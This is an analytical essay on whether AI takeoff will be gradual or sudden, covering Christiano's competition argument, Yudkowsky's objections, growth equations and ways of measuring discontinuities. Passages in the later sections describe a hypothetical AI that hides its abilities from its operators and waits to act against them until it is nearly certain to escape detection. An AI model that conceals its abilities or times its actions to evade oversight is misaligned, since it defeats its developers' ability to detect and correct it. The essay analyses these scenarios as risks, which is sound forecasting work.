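# Gradual or discontinuous AI takeoff, and what competing developers optimise

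## What takeoff means and why continuity depends on the quantity measured

*Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The idea goes back at least to the statistician I. J. Good, who argued in 1965 that a machine better than any person at intellectual work could also design better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Some researchers expect AI to pass through the intermediate levels gradually, with each new system modestly better than the last, while others expect a jump. If AI improves gradually, developers can learn from the failures of weak systems before they build strong ones, and rivals have a better chance of staying close to each other. If it jumps, the first system that matters may arrive with little warning.

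### How long, and how smooth

People have mostly debated this using the terms "slow takeoff" and "fast takeoff", which have caused much confusion because writers define them differently. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, defined them by clock time: a slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, a moderate one months or years, and a fast one minutes to days. Later writers used "slow" for a takeoff in which growth speeds up by stages, however long the stages last. *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, an online catalogue, lists about a dozen meanings, some of which concern whether one project leaves all the others behind rather than speed or smoothness.

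How long takeoff lasts and how smooth it is are separate questions. A takeoff is *continuous*, or gradual, when each step is close to what the earlier trend predicts, but it may still take only months. In *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"*, Raemon weakly expects smooth takeoffs to be faster in calendar time. In a smooth takeoff, developers use AI for AI development early, and the gains speed up further development for years. In a sharp one, nobody applies AI seriously to AI development until near the end.

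*Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares a smooth but fast takeoff to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though points a millimetre apart differ only slightly in height. The essay is about a model by the researcher Tom Davidson, who predicts about three years between AI that can do 20% of human jobs, by economic value, and AI that can do all of them. He predicts significantly superhuman systems within another year.

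The mathematics of growth makes the same point more exactly. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, starts from an equation that many models of AI progress share. Let A be some measure of an AI system's cognitive capability, and let its rate of change depend on its present level:

dA/dt = kA^r

With r = 0, capability grows in a straight line. With r = 1, it grows exponentially, so every doubling takes the same time. With r above 1, each doubling takes less time than the one before, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. If r = 2, for example, each doubling takes half as long as the last. When the first takes four years, the next takes two years, then one year, then six months, and infinitely many doublings fit into eight years. The curve doesn't jump at any point before then. Ord is not sure that anyone in the field expects capability to actually become infinite,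 since some limit would stop the process first. But a continuous equation can still describe a change that is extremely abrupt to anyone living through it.

### World output as the yardstick

In 2018, the AI researcher Paul Christiano proposed a definition of "slow takeoff" that was meant to be checkable. Takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles. (Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year doubling.) At 3% growth a year, output doubles in about 23 years. A four-year doubling needs about 19% a year, and a one-year doubling needs 100%. Christiano chose output because he thought it was a good indicator of other large effects of AI, including military advantage.

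Past economic growth mostly passes this test. Daniel Kokotajlo, writing for the research project AI Impacts, looked for periods in which world output doubled without first having doubled over an interval four times as long. He found two apparent cases, one between 4000 and 3000 BC and a less certain one between 10,000 and 4000 BC, around the beginning of agriculture. The records for both are thin. The Industrial Revolution passes the test, so a takeoff that failed it would be more sudden than anything in the economic record of the last five thousand years.

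Christiano's test, however, separates milder acceleration from sharper acceleration, which is a reasonable distinction to care about but doesn't show whether growth is continuous. In the growth equation with r = 2, a four-year doubling finishes before the first one-year doubling begins, so the takeoff counts as slow, although the curve reaches infinity two years after that one-year doubling starts. With r above 3, growth accelerates so sharply that no four-year doubling finishes in time, so the takeoff counts as fast, even though both curves are smooth.

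Kokotajlo objects instead that output may respond only after the outcome is decided. He argues that the important event for decisions about AI risk is the "point of no return", when people lose most of their ability to reduce that risk. Nobody has shown that the AI abilities that would bring on this point are the same ones that would speed up economic growth, or that the two effects would follow after similar delays. An AI system might be too expensive to do ordinary jobs and still be good enough at politics to put a faction in power. New products need factories, permits and customers, while a political takeover might need none of these. His historical precedent is European conquest. By 1700 European powers directly ruled most of the Americas and dominated the world's oceans, but world output was still roughly on its ancient trend and did not pick up noticeably until about 1850.

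Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of a sudden takeoff, predicted in a chat-room debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021) that economic growth would stay at around 5% a year until an AI system killed everyone. He expected regulation and slow adoption to keep output on its existing trend long after AI technology had departed from its previous trend.

Kokotajlo grants that growth could instead come first, with the point of no return years later. His argument leaves Christiano's test useful only if world output does double in four years, which would be strong evidence that takeoff was gradual, at least in its economic effects. Ordinary growth would be weak evidence, since it is consistent with a sudden takeoff that has not begun, a gradual one whose effects lag, or no takeoff at all.

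### Targets, proxies and Goodhart's law

If output lags, we can measure AI systems directly, but we then need to ask what anyone is trying to increase. An *optimisation target* is the quantity that a developer, a training process or natural selection actually increases. Natural selection, for example, increases the number of surviving descendants, and changes in an animal's skill at mathematics are a side effect. Christiano's argument that competition makes takeoff gradual depends on this idea because it applies only to the quantities that rivals are working to increase.

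Developers can rarely measure their target directly, so they use a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that stands in for the target, as exam marks stand in for understanding. A *benchmark* is a proxy that consists of a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which developers use to compare AI systems. For example, a benchmark might contain five hundred software bugs, each with an automatic check that a repair has to pass.

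*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a proxy tends to lose its link with what it stands for once people optimise it. A school that drills its pupils on past papers raises their marks without teaching them much more. The economist Charles Goodhart wrote in 1975 that a statistical regularity "will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it". *Embedded Agency* (2019), following an earlier classification by David Manheim and Scott Garrabrant, lists four mechanisms, of which two matter most for measuring AI. In *regressional* Goodhart, the proxy and the goal correlate imperfectly, so whoever picks the highest score is partly selecting for luck and should expect the result to fall somewhat short of what the score suggests. In *extremal* Goodhart, optimisation pushes a system outside the range in which people observed the correlation, where it may not hold. This can happen with little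 or no warning, since mild optimisation may never reveal the problem.

How bad this gets depends on how the errors are distributed. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) treats the simplest case, in which the measure M equals the goal G plus a random discrepancy. If the discrepancy follows a normal distribution, where very large errors are vanishingly rare, the effect is weak. If it has a power-law distribution with a thicker tail than the goal's, very large errors are common enough that the correlation between M and G turns negative among the highest values of M, so a higher score there tends to go with a lower G.

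A benchmark score therefore may not show whether an ability is improving gradually or suddenly. A developer who trains towards a benchmark can raise the score suddenly while the ability improves slowly. Once most systems score near the maximum, the benchmark can no longer show a sudden improvement in ability.

### Measuring a jump in years of progress

AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) measures the size of a jump, or discontinuity, by how many extra years of progress at the earlier rate it represents. Suppose the best machine of some kind stood at 600 units five years ago, and progress had been running at two units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The 200-unit gain equals a hundred years of progress at the earlier rate, and five years have passed, so the discontinuity is 95 years. AI Impacts counts anything over ten years as moderate and anything over a hundred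 as large. It calls a discontinuity "robust" only if the earlier trend was clear enough for the new point to count as a real departure from it.

Every such number depends on two choices, one of which is the shape assumed for the earlier trend. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, the researchers fit straight lines or exponentials by default and use judgment to decide between them. The steamship *Great Eastern* was about 400 years ahead of the trend in ship size if that trend was exponential, but only 11 or 13 years ahead if it was hyperbolic.

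The other choice is which quantity to measure. Even for a cotton gin, a machine that takes the seeds out of cotton, the same page lists eight candidates, from cotton ginned per worker per day to the number of injuries. Whether nuclear weapons were a discontinuity depends on the quantity chosen. They released far more energy per unit of weight, an advance equal to about seven thousand years of earlier progress in explosives, but the rather weak evidence on explosive power per dollar shows no clear progress.

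### One improvement on three measures

With AI systems, simple arithmetic can produce the same disagreement. Imagine a model that carries out a task in steps, where one wrong step ruins the whole task. If it gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps with probability p^t. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn this round to find the length of task, H, at which the model succeeds with probability s:

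H = ln(s) / ln(p)

Suppose a developer releases three models a year apart, with success rates per step of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99. The last two columns of the table use AI Impacts' method to show how many years of progress the second year's gain is worth, with the first year's gain as the earlier trend.

| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model | Second gain, straight-line trend | Second gain, exponential trend |
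|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success on one step | 90% | 95% | 99% | 0.8 years | 0.8 years |
| Success on a 50-step task | 0.5% | 7.7% | 60.5% | about 7 years | 0.8 years |
| Longest task finished half the time | 7 steps | 14 steps | 69 steps | about 8 years | 2.3 years |

On the top row, progress has slowed slightly. On the middle row, the third model either makes seven years of progress in one or falls a little short of the trend, depending on which curve the observer drew through the first two points. On the bottom row, it beats the trend with either curve. None of these results would reach the ten-year threshold for a moderate discontinuity. But all three rows cover the same three models, and someone who looked only at the top row would conclude that the field was slowing down.

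The bottom row follows this pattern because, when errors are rare, H is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate. Halving the error rate therefore doubles the length of task the model can do. Raising per-step accuracy from 99% to 99.9%, a gain of less than one percentage point, raises H from 69 steps to about 690. Which row matters depends on the use. The top row matters to a person who checks every step before the next one begins. The middle row matters to a firm that wants to hand over a 50-step job unsupervised, and for that firm the second model is nearly useless while the third is worth trying. The same arithmetic comes up in a dispute over whether language models acquire abilities suddenly.

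The example assumes that the error rate stays constant through the task and that the model never corrects a mistake. Sinha and colleagues make both assumptions for illustration only, and the first did not hold in their own experiment. They gave models a dictionary that paired common words with numbers, named one word per turn, and asked for a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best of this group fell below 50% success on the whole task within 15 turns, because accuracy per turn dropped as the task went on. Accuracy dropped further when the researchers planted mistakes in the record of earlier turns. Models that reason at length before answering did not become more error-prone after their own mistakes.

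On longer and more realistic work, the error rate seems to move the other way. The research organisation METR measures an AI agent's *time horizon*, the length of task it completes half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled human. *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025) proposed that agents fail at a constant rate per minute of that human time. If so, the time horizon is a half-life, and the length of task that an agent completes 80% of the time is about a third of it. Later analyses found that failure rates decline as a task proceeds, and Ord, who had proposed the constant rate, withdrew it. But *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) points out that curves of success against task length cannot establish a declining rate either. If some tasks are harder than others, agents fail early on the hard ones, and the tasks still running later are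 the easy ones. Failure then appears to become rarer even if the rate within each task never changes. To tell whether the rate declines within a task, researchers have to run the same task many times.

Either correction would change the figures in the table, but the rows would still differ, because a long task needs many things to go right and a single step needs only one.

### Three positions

Yudkowsky concedes that one can always find some quantity that changed continuously before an event, but argues that the event can still be abrupt. The main positions are therefore clearest when each is stated with the quantity it concerns. Christiano and other gradualists hold that the usefulness of AI systems, and world output with it, will rise through every intermediate level because many competing developers are working to make AI more useful. Yudkowsky and those who agree with him hold that general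 ability, which carries over to problems a system never trained on, can jump after a small change in design, possibly while world output is still on its old trend. A third group considers the speed of AI progress itself and holds that automated research could lead to a *self-sustaining acceleration*. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) defines this as the point at which AI systems are enough to speed up AI progress without any growth in outside inputs such as human labour or training compute.

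## The case that competition makes takeoff gradual

The argument for gradual takeoff begins with a commonplace about engineering. Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, observed that a slightly worse version of something is usually easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will probably build a slightly worse version of a very powerful AI first. He added that the worse version would still transform the world, with growth almost as fast and military abilities almost as great. Competition is the reason to expect that somebody will bother to build it. Christiano developed the argument over several years of replies to critics, and it comes down to four premises:

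1. Many well-funded developers are working on AI by the time it becomes powerful.
2. They are all trying to make their systems as useful as possible.
3. A slightly worse system is easier to build, so it can exist earlier.
4. A slightly worse system is nearly as valuable, so somebody does build it, sells it and puts the income into the next one.

If all four are true, the usefulness of the best AI system rises through the intermediate levels and doesn't jump.

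### What each premise contributes

The number of developers and the size of their budgets matter because the first serious team to enter a neglected field can find large improvements that others have missed. Christiano explains the success of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, this way. Individual programmers had built the best earlier programs, and DeepMind was a large laboratory. Even so, he thinks the jump was worth only a few years of progress. In his 2021 debate with Yudkowsky, he put spending on AI research at roughly $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions by the time AI was automating its own development, with skilled labour as the main limit. At that level of spending, developers should already have found the easy improvements. He said his view would move towards Yudkowsky's if total spending went from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year.

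The argument predicts smooth growth in usefulness because it assumes that developers are optimising for usefulness. Developers always face trade-offs, such as between a system that can learn almost anything and one that is cheap and quick. If generality is very useful, they will accept a slow and expensive system to get it, so it should first appear in a weak form. If they were aiming at something else, they could miss a large improvement in usefulness for years. The blogger Scott Alexander, in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, imagines a company that designs ever better products but has forgotten to set up a sales department. When it finally creates one, sales go from almost nothing to millions overnight. Christiano thinks the gap between chimpanzees and humans arose in a similar way, because natural selection was not optimising for engineering ability. Whether AI developers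 pursue usefulness or something easier to measure is a separate factual question.

Some technologies do nothing below a certain threshold, so a worse but working version of them can't exist earlier. Christiano calls nuclear weapons the biggest exception to his rule. He says he would be largely persuaded of a sudden takeoff if the arguments for a threshold in AI were anywhere near as good as those for one in nuclear physics, but he has not found any that are.

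The claim about value connects what developers could build with what they do build. Christiano argues that if somebody can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it was almost certainly worth somebody's while to raise half as much and train an AI that could "merely radically transform the world", because this would bring in six months of enormous profits. Yudkowsky objects most strongly to this claim. He readily grants that an earlier system will contain 95% of the technology, but denies that it must therefore have even 10% of the effect.

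### An invented case

Suppose firms pay people $100 billion a year to check insurance claims. In two years, developers could build a system that does 40% of this work, and in four years, one that does 80%. If the weaker system saves its users $40 billion a year, it is worth $80 billion over the two years before the stronger one arrives. If it costs $10 billion to develop, somebody will develop it. The same reasoning applies to a system that does 20% of the work, and to even weaker ones. When the stronger system goes on sale, the value of AI in this job therefore doubles from $40 billion a year to $80 billion, instead of rising to $80 billion from nothing.

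Sales of the weaker system also make the stronger one arrive sooner, because they pay for research and attract rivals. This is why Christiano says that a slower takeoff means faster progress, because AI has large effects on the world sooner than it would if the weak systems were useless.

The conclusion depends heavily on the numbers. If the weaker system becomes possible only two weeks before the stronger one, it is worth about $1.5 billion in that time, and nobody will spend $10 billion on it. Nobody will spend that much either if a system that does 40% of the work saves only $2 billion a year because the job is hard to divide. The developer also won't collect everything users save. Yudkowsky pointed out in the 2021 debate that when several firms sell the same thing, they may earn much less than the value they produce. The premises are therefore in some tension, because the rivals who are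 supposed to make progress smooth also reduce the reward for each intermediate step. The argument can still hold as long as developers expect to earn more than they spend.

### What the argument leaves open

Abilities that nobody is trying to increase may still improve suddenly. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* quotes Christiano as saying that features of a technology which nobody is optimising "change rapidly all the time". A developer that trains its model to write better software might find that the model has also become much better at breaking into computers. The argument from competition does not imply that the ability to break into computers would improve gradually.

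The argument also doesn't rule out an intelligence explosion, which Christiano expects. He thinks AI that improves AI will produce "runaway growth", but that systems that are mediocre at it will come before systems that are good at it. At some point AI might double the speed of the whole field of AI research, then double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. This is smooth growth, of the kind in Ord's equation when r is above 1. Christiano argues that if some final system could improve itself to an overwhelming level in a day, a system that could do it in a month would have existed years earlier, and the explosion would have started with that system.

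Christiano expects the change to be visible when AI's contribution overtakes that of human researchers. Suppose people contribute a steady 100 units of progress a year and AI contributes one unit, doubling every year. At first the total grows by 1% a year. In the year AI goes from 64 units to 128, the total grows by 39%, and two years later it grows by 72%. Total growth speeds up sharply within a few years, even though AI's contribution keeps doubling at the same rate. In 2021 he guessed that AI's impact would take about a year to double around this crossover, whereas a believer in sudden takeoff might say weeks.

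He is moderately confident in all this. In a discussion after the debate, he gave about a 30% chance to a fast takeoff by his own test of world output, and 10–20% to the more extreme kind that Yudkowsky expects. He also said that his prediction of gradual growth in the performance of AI systems didn't mean AI was safe, or even that the danger would emerge gradually.

### Jobs that need every step

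In the invented case, a system that does 40% of a job is worth half as much as one that does 80%. Many jobs don't seem to work like that. If a system completes only the first four of ten steps in checking a claim, the claim is still unsettled, and nobody will pay 40% of the price for that work.

In what economists call O-ring production, one bad component can ruin the whole product. The name comes from the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle *Challenger*. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) applies the idea to work that consists of steps in a fixed order. In its model, the benefit of automating one step depends on whether AI can do that step and its neighbours as a single block, from start to finish. Better AI may therefore bring little benefit until it is good enough to make longer blocks worthwhile.

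For example, suppose each step takes a worker an hour, and giving the AI a block of consecutive steps and checking the result takes the worker 50 minutes. An AI that can do steps two and four, but not step three, saves two hours of work but requires 100 minutes of handoff and checking, so the firm gains 20 minutes. A slightly better AI that can also do step three handles all three steps as one block. It saves three hours and requires 50 minutes, so the firm gains 130 minutes, more than six times as much.

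The usual answer is that people do the steps the AI can't. If handing work over takes little time, a worker whose AI does four of the ten steps needs six hours for each claim and can process about 1.7 times as many. Automating eight steps raises that to five times as many, but even the weaker system is well worth buying. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) gives a reason to expect this arrangement to be common. The cost of making an AI system more accurate rises steeply as accuracy approaches the level a job requires, so a firm often does best to stop short of that level and have people do the rest. In the paper's model, partial automation is often the most common outcome.

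How much people can make up for what AI can't do depends on the economy as well as on the job. In *GATE* (2025), a model of AI automation and economic growth, it depends on how easily more of one kind of work can substitute for less of another, and on how fast workers can move into the tasks that only people can do. If substitution is hard, those tasks hold back everything else. In one version of the model, all workers can move at once. In another, workers are tied for life to the task they were trained for, so people whose tasks AI takes over can't help with the remaining ones. Real labour markets are somewhere in between.

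Neither side can settle the matter with these models, but both can be right, since a threshold in one workflow needn't produce a jump in the whole economy. Different jobs will cross their thresholds at different times, so total output can rise fairly smoothly while individual jobs change abruptly. I think this is a good defence of the claim about world output, though it is weaker if one workflow matters far more than the others, as AI research would if automating it led to an explosion.

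*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* considers this case and sides with Christiano. Alexander treats research as something that human labour and AI labour produce together. As AI improves, each breakthrough takes fewer human hours, and it will take a thousandth of an hour before it takes none, so removing people entirely makes little difference. Yudkowsky might answer that no AI could do two-thirds of groundbreaking research without being general enough to do all of it. Alexander doubts this, because in some laboratories interns do much of the work but still need a brilliant professor for some of the problems. The example shows that some parts of research are harder than others, but the interns have general human intelligence, so it doesn't show that a less general machine could do their share.

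### Regulation and slow adoption

Even a weaker system that works well may earn little if nobody is allowed to use it. In the 2021 debate, Yudkowsky argued that technology no longer limits much of the economy. Scientists can design a vaccine in a day, he said, but then spend years getting permission to sell it. He expects the same of AI. The company that builds the fatal system might be able to build a true self-driving car with the same technology, but the system would end the world years before regulators would have approved the car. Weaker systems would then have no large effects or profits, and people outside the laboratory would see an abrupt step from the last harmless system to the first dangerous one.

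Christiano replied that at least one country would probably let people build things, and he listed industries where AI could raise output, including factories, solar panels, robots, mining equipment and semiconductors. He also thought that AI could reach a few hundred billion dollars of revenue a year largely by taking over research and development that technology companies already pay for, which wouldn't require the whole population to adopt anything. Google alone was already about 1% of the American economy, and he imagined it and its peers growing to 10% or 20%. He also expects deployment delays to shrink gradually, because present AI is slow to deploy and very powerful AI will be quick, so the systems in between should take an intermediate time.

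These answers seem to me to support the competition argument better than they support Christiano's test of takeoff speed. Competition can keep usefulness rising gradually as long as *some* customers pay enough to fund the next system, and software companies can buy AI tools without asking a regulator. Yudkowsky named coding assistants as a relatively unregulated product, and said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would look in a market like that. But Christiano's test involves world output doubling in four years, which also needs houses, power stations and factories, all of which require permits.

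Christiano concedes that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people would not or could not use AI to speed up AI research, for reasons unrelated to its abilities, and then one day started to. Years of unused improvement would take effect at once. A rule that kept AI systems out of AI laboratories could therefore make takeoff less gradual if it were later lifted. Alexander notes in his account of Yudkowsky's view that an AI could have a similar effect by hiding its abilities from its developers, because everyone would see slow progress until the AI no longer had a reason to hide.

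### A small approach inside a crowded field

The premise about many developers is hard to apply because it depends on what counts as the field. A participant in the discussion after the debate gave the example of the Wright brothers. Few people were working on aeroplanes before 1903, but plenty were working on flight if we include balloons and airships. Suppose a small AI team invents some "Technology X" which overtakes everything else and leads to an explosion. A defender of the competition argument could then say that the argument never applied, because AI was a crowded field but Technology X was not. We can't predict much with the argument if its defenders can always redefine the field afterwards.

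Yudkowsky thinks that such cases are normal. He argues that competing investors often put their money into the wrong approaches and leave gaps between them. He sees nothing in the history of technology that rules out somebody spending $1 billion on the decisive approach to AI before anyone else has spent $100 million on it, even while the industry as a whole is spending trillions.

Christiano responds by drawing the boundary around the task. He says he would be surprised if a technology that few people were working on suddenly and rapidly overtook the best existing methods at something people care about a lot, even something as broad as making money. He says this happens sometimes but accounts for a minority of progress. This is a real prediction because we can list the tasks people care about before anybody invents Technology X.

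He also says that when a new approach does win, it usually starts out worse than the old one and takes years of work to catch up. In a small field nobody notices it until it overtakes, but in a field with a lot of money people see it improving and invest heavily well before then. He thinks solar power, digital computers, early cars and deep learning (the training of large neural networks that underlies today's AI) all followed this pattern. An observer can therefore follow the smooth progress of both approaches and estimate when the new one will overtake the old.

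One difficulty with this is that the warning may be short. Christiano thought AI was reasonably likely to look fairly different within twenty years, and only somewhat unlikely to within five. His critic replied that Technology X might become dangerous as a laboratory demonstration, long before it was good enough to sell, in which case the commercial curves would cross too late to help anyone.

The other difficulty is that Christiano may have cause and effect reversed. He argues that having many developers makes progress smooth, but smooth progress could instead attract many developers. A field that offers many small, profitable improvements can employ thousands of people of ordinary talent, while a field that offers only a few enormous ones can't. If so, the number of people working on AI today is evidence that small improvements are available now, but only weak evidence about whether a large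 one will become available later. Progress in a big field probably does average out somewhat, because disappointments elsewhere offset a lucky discovery in one area, but this works poorly if one discovery can matter more than all the others together.

### What would count against it

The clearest evidence against the argument would be an unexpected product that was immediately worth a great deal. Christiano said in 2021 that if an unexpected prototype could end the world without warning, we should also expect products worth $100 billion a year to appear without warning. He expected instead that a new product such as Codex, OpenAI's coding model, would soon earn less than $10 million a year and perhaps double annually after that. More generally, he is surprised when research produces something worth far more than it cost, though a tenfold return doesn't surprise him if someone picked the case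 because it went well.

For the test to be fair, the product would have to beat the best earlier system at a task people already valued, on a measure chosen in advance. Otherwise someone defending the argument can say afterwards that few developers were competing in that field, and a critic can always find some measure that jumped.

*IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* records a later test, based on world output. Christiano proposed to bet on whether automation would push real growth above 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045. He gave this a 25% chance. Yudkowsky would win if, for example, the economy grew by 50% in one year after growing by less than 10% the year before. Four years of 10% growth compound to 46%, well short of the doubling in Christiano's original test. The trouble with any such bet is that Yudkowsky expects steady growth until disaster, so he would have little time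 to collect if he were right.

Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually found a question they could settle sooner, which was whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a contest for school pupils, by the end of 2025. Early in 2022 Christiano gave this a probability of 8% and Yudkowsky more than 16%. Christiano also put the chance that an AI would solve the contest's hardest problem below 4%. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind announced gold-level results. According to *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold*, OpenAI claimed that its model was not built for the contest and used only general-purpose techniques.

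Yudkowsky's forecast was better, but the result is weak evidence of a jump. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* points out that AI systems were already performing at about this level. Two months earlier, Google had announced that its Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Think model had solved a problem of medium-to-high difficulty from the American olympiad. If a forecaster has the trend wrong, a system can beat the forecast by several years without departing from its recent trend. Christiano had said in advance that a gold medal would make him expect powerful AI sooner, and might raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to 40%. That changes when he expects takeoff, but leaves open whether the last steps will be small.

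## The case that takeoff will be discontinuous

Yudkowsky accepts most of what Christiano says about engineering, but he thinks a technology's effect on the world can jump even when the technology improves in small steps. He gave several separate reasons for this in their 2021 debate. He also complained that people treat any scenario he sketches as if his whole view depended on it, and think they have refuted him when they find a flaw in that scenario.

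### Precursors with little effect

One of Yudkowsky's main examples is the first nuclear reactor, a pile of uranium and graphite that physicists built in a squash court at the University of Chicago. An hour before the pile could sustain a chain reaction, it was already close to doing so. Whether a pile can sustain one depends on its multiplication factor, the average number of neutrons in the next generation for each neutron in this one. Over 10,000 generations, a burst of neutrons shrinks to about 1/22,000 of its original size if the factor is 0.999, but grows about 22,000-fold if it is 1.001. Earlier experimental piles had produced hardly any net power.

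Yudkowsky said he had trouble thinking of any clear case where having 95% of a technology brought 10% of its effect. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their 1903 Flyer, but these weren't aeroplanes that flew 80% slower. He asked which company had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas before Amazon and now has 10% of Amazon's value, and which cryptocurrency came out a year before Bitcoin with nearly all of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions.

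Christiano answered a week later, in a conversation with Cotra and Yudkowsky. He said that the Flyer had to become much better before it mattered, and that aviation was becoming an industry by the time it mattered. He thinks this is also why so few people were working on aeroplanes. If he is right, the step from not flying to flying was abrupt in engineering but small in usefulness, which is what his argument is about.

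The reactor is a better example for Yudkowsky, but even there the growth rate passes smoothly through zero. A reactor with a multiplication factor of 1.0001 takes ten times as long to double its neutrons as one with a factor of 1.001, so a slow chain reaction is possible before a fast one. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who took part in the conversation, framed the dispute about AI as how long a system would need to improve itself, without human help, into something overwhelmingly powerful. For weak systems the answer is "never". Yudkowsky expects the answer to go from "never" to a short time, while Christiano expects it to start out long and then perhaps halve every year. Both agreed that a system needing two years will come before one needing two hours, but they disagreed about whether it will come more than two years before. If it doesn't, the faster system will finish first.

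Yudkowsky's example from within AI is AlphaGo, which he says broke the trend in Go with little new technology. Christiano had thought the jump equalled only a few years of progress, but he raised his estimate when he went through the figures. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year on the Elo scale, which rates players by their results against each other. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, was about 3,200 points above the 2012 program he compared it with. That is 16 years of progress in about five, which put AlphaZero 11 years ahead of the trend. Christiano then allowed for extra hardware and a bias in the ratings, and his best guess was ten years, which is AI Impacts' threshold for a moderate discontinuity. He still attributed the jump to the earlier lack of investment in Go.

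### Thresholds in the world

Some thresholds lie outside the AI system. Yudkowsky imagines an AI that can hide 95% of the meaning of its actions from its operators. It does nothing, because it doesn't want them to catch it. A later AI acts because it is very certain that it can hide everything.

An AI's behaviour could change abruptly even if its abilities improve gradually. Suppose an AI that acted against its operators would lose 99 times as much if caught as it would gain if it succeeded. It would then do best to wait until its chance of escaping detection was above 99%. Its skill at concealment could rise steadily for years, taking that chance from 50% to 98%, without any change in its behaviour. A gain of another percentage point or two would then lead it to act.

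There might be a precursor here too, but people could misread it. An AI that partly understands its situation would avoid behaviour that its operators would detect as bad. Yudkowsky expects most operators to be pleased and conclude that they have a good AI. The operators might also hide what their system can do. If it can design tiny machines, but not well enough to protect the world from other people's AI, a demonstration would only attract unwelcome attention.

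Competition does little to make crossing a threshold of this kind more gradual, since no customer pays for an AI that can deceive its own developer. But the argument that the threshold matters assumes that AI systems will have aims their developers don't share and will plan around detection.

Yudkowsky thinks the economy contains similar thresholds. A 10% better version of e-gold, an early digital currency, would have been useless because e-gold was already illegal. Somebody had to invent Bitcoin, which regulators couldn't easily stop. He also says that a car that can drive itself in 99% of road situations is worth almost nothing, although people could build a city around such cars if new cities were allowed.

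This is part of why he expects world output to stay on trend until the end. Output is the sum of many small things, and most products pass through many stages, so a great improvement at one stage is soon limited by another. Flawless machine translation, for example, would leave most barriers to trade and migration in place, because they aren't about language. He thinks only something that can bypass the rest of the economy, such as self-replicating machines designed by an AI, could move output off the trend permanently.

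Cotra objected that AI could bring huge gains in industries that face little regulation and don't deal with the public, such as chip design, manufacturing and logistics. Yudkowsky partly agreed. He said that if the production of computing power were 2.5% of world output and then quadrupled, he would start to see this as part of a runaway process. But it would raise world output by only 7.5%, too little to show up much in Christiano's test.

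### A small change that brings general ability

Yudkowsky also thinks that cognitive ability itself can jump. His main evidence is human evolution, which Christiano interprets differently. Natural selection added relatively few genes to an ape that couldn't do engineering and produced one that could. Yudkowsky infers that, for some possible mind designs, "you move a bump and get a lump of capability out the other side".

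He contrasted this with the AI of 2021. Developers train neural networks by *gradient descent*, which adjusts the numbers inside a model little by little to reduce its errors. He thought this stored a vast number of shallow patterns from very large datasets, so GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, could handle many kinds of text without generalising much beyond them. He conceded that gradient descent leads to general ability a little more gradually than evolution did, and that shallow systems might have large effects. But he saw no reason why researchers couldn't find the deeper kind of generality first. Once they had it, he thought, they could build a mind a hundred times larger by buying a hundred times as many chips.

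Yudkowsky argues that Christiano's forecast for world output requires an AI that is general enough to double output in four years but not general enough to build a much better AI. It also has to arrive at least four years before any AI that could. He calls this "asking for a specific miracle". The objection counts against the four-year doubling, but it counts less against the claim that usefulness will rise gradually, which requires only a series of systems that are each somewhat more general than the last.

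In *Quick Nate/Eliezer comments on discontinuity*, Nate Soares, a colleague of Yudkowsky's, says he expects different teams to build different systems, some of which will learn far faster than anything before them. He thinks this matters more than whether a single system will leap ahead while it learns. For example, DeepMind created AlphaZero by rebuilding AlphaGo's design, not by training AlphaGo further, and the new system learned much faster. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that by a discontinuity she, too, usually means one system doing much better than the previous one, so her organisation's way of measuring discontinuities fits Soares's claim.

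### Ideas that arrive late

In *Continuing the takeoffs debate* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo gave two more reasons to expect jumps, neither of which requires a special kind of cognition. He begins with a difference between AI and most other technologies. Engineers design a bridge in detail, but AI researchers only set up a training process, which then designs the neural network. Progress therefore depends directly on computing power (compute) as well as on human insight.

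Ngo asks whether more compute makes an insight less valuable or more valuable. If less, the two are *substitutes*, and steady growth in compute smooths out the irregular arrival of ideas. If more, they are *complements*, and an insight that researchers find late produces a bigger jump than it would have earlier.

How much bigger depends on what the insight does. Suppose compute grows tenfold every year, and researchers find the insight either when they have 10,000 units of compute or four years later, when they have 100 million. The table shows how many years of progress at the earlier rate the insight is worth in each case.

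| What the idea does | Found at 10,000 units | Found at 100 million units |
|---|---|---|
| Does the work of 10,000 extra units of compute | 0.3 years | almost nothing |
| Makes every unit of compute go ten times as far | 1 year | 1 year |
| Raises a system's score from the square root of compute to compute itself | 4 years | 8 years |

In the top row, compute and insight are substitutes. In the middle row, they are complements in the ordinary sense, since the late discovery saves 10,000 times as much compute as the early one, but the jump is no bigger when measured in years of progress. Ngo's argument therefore leads to larger discontinuities only if some ideas change how quickly performance rises with compute, as in the bottom row.

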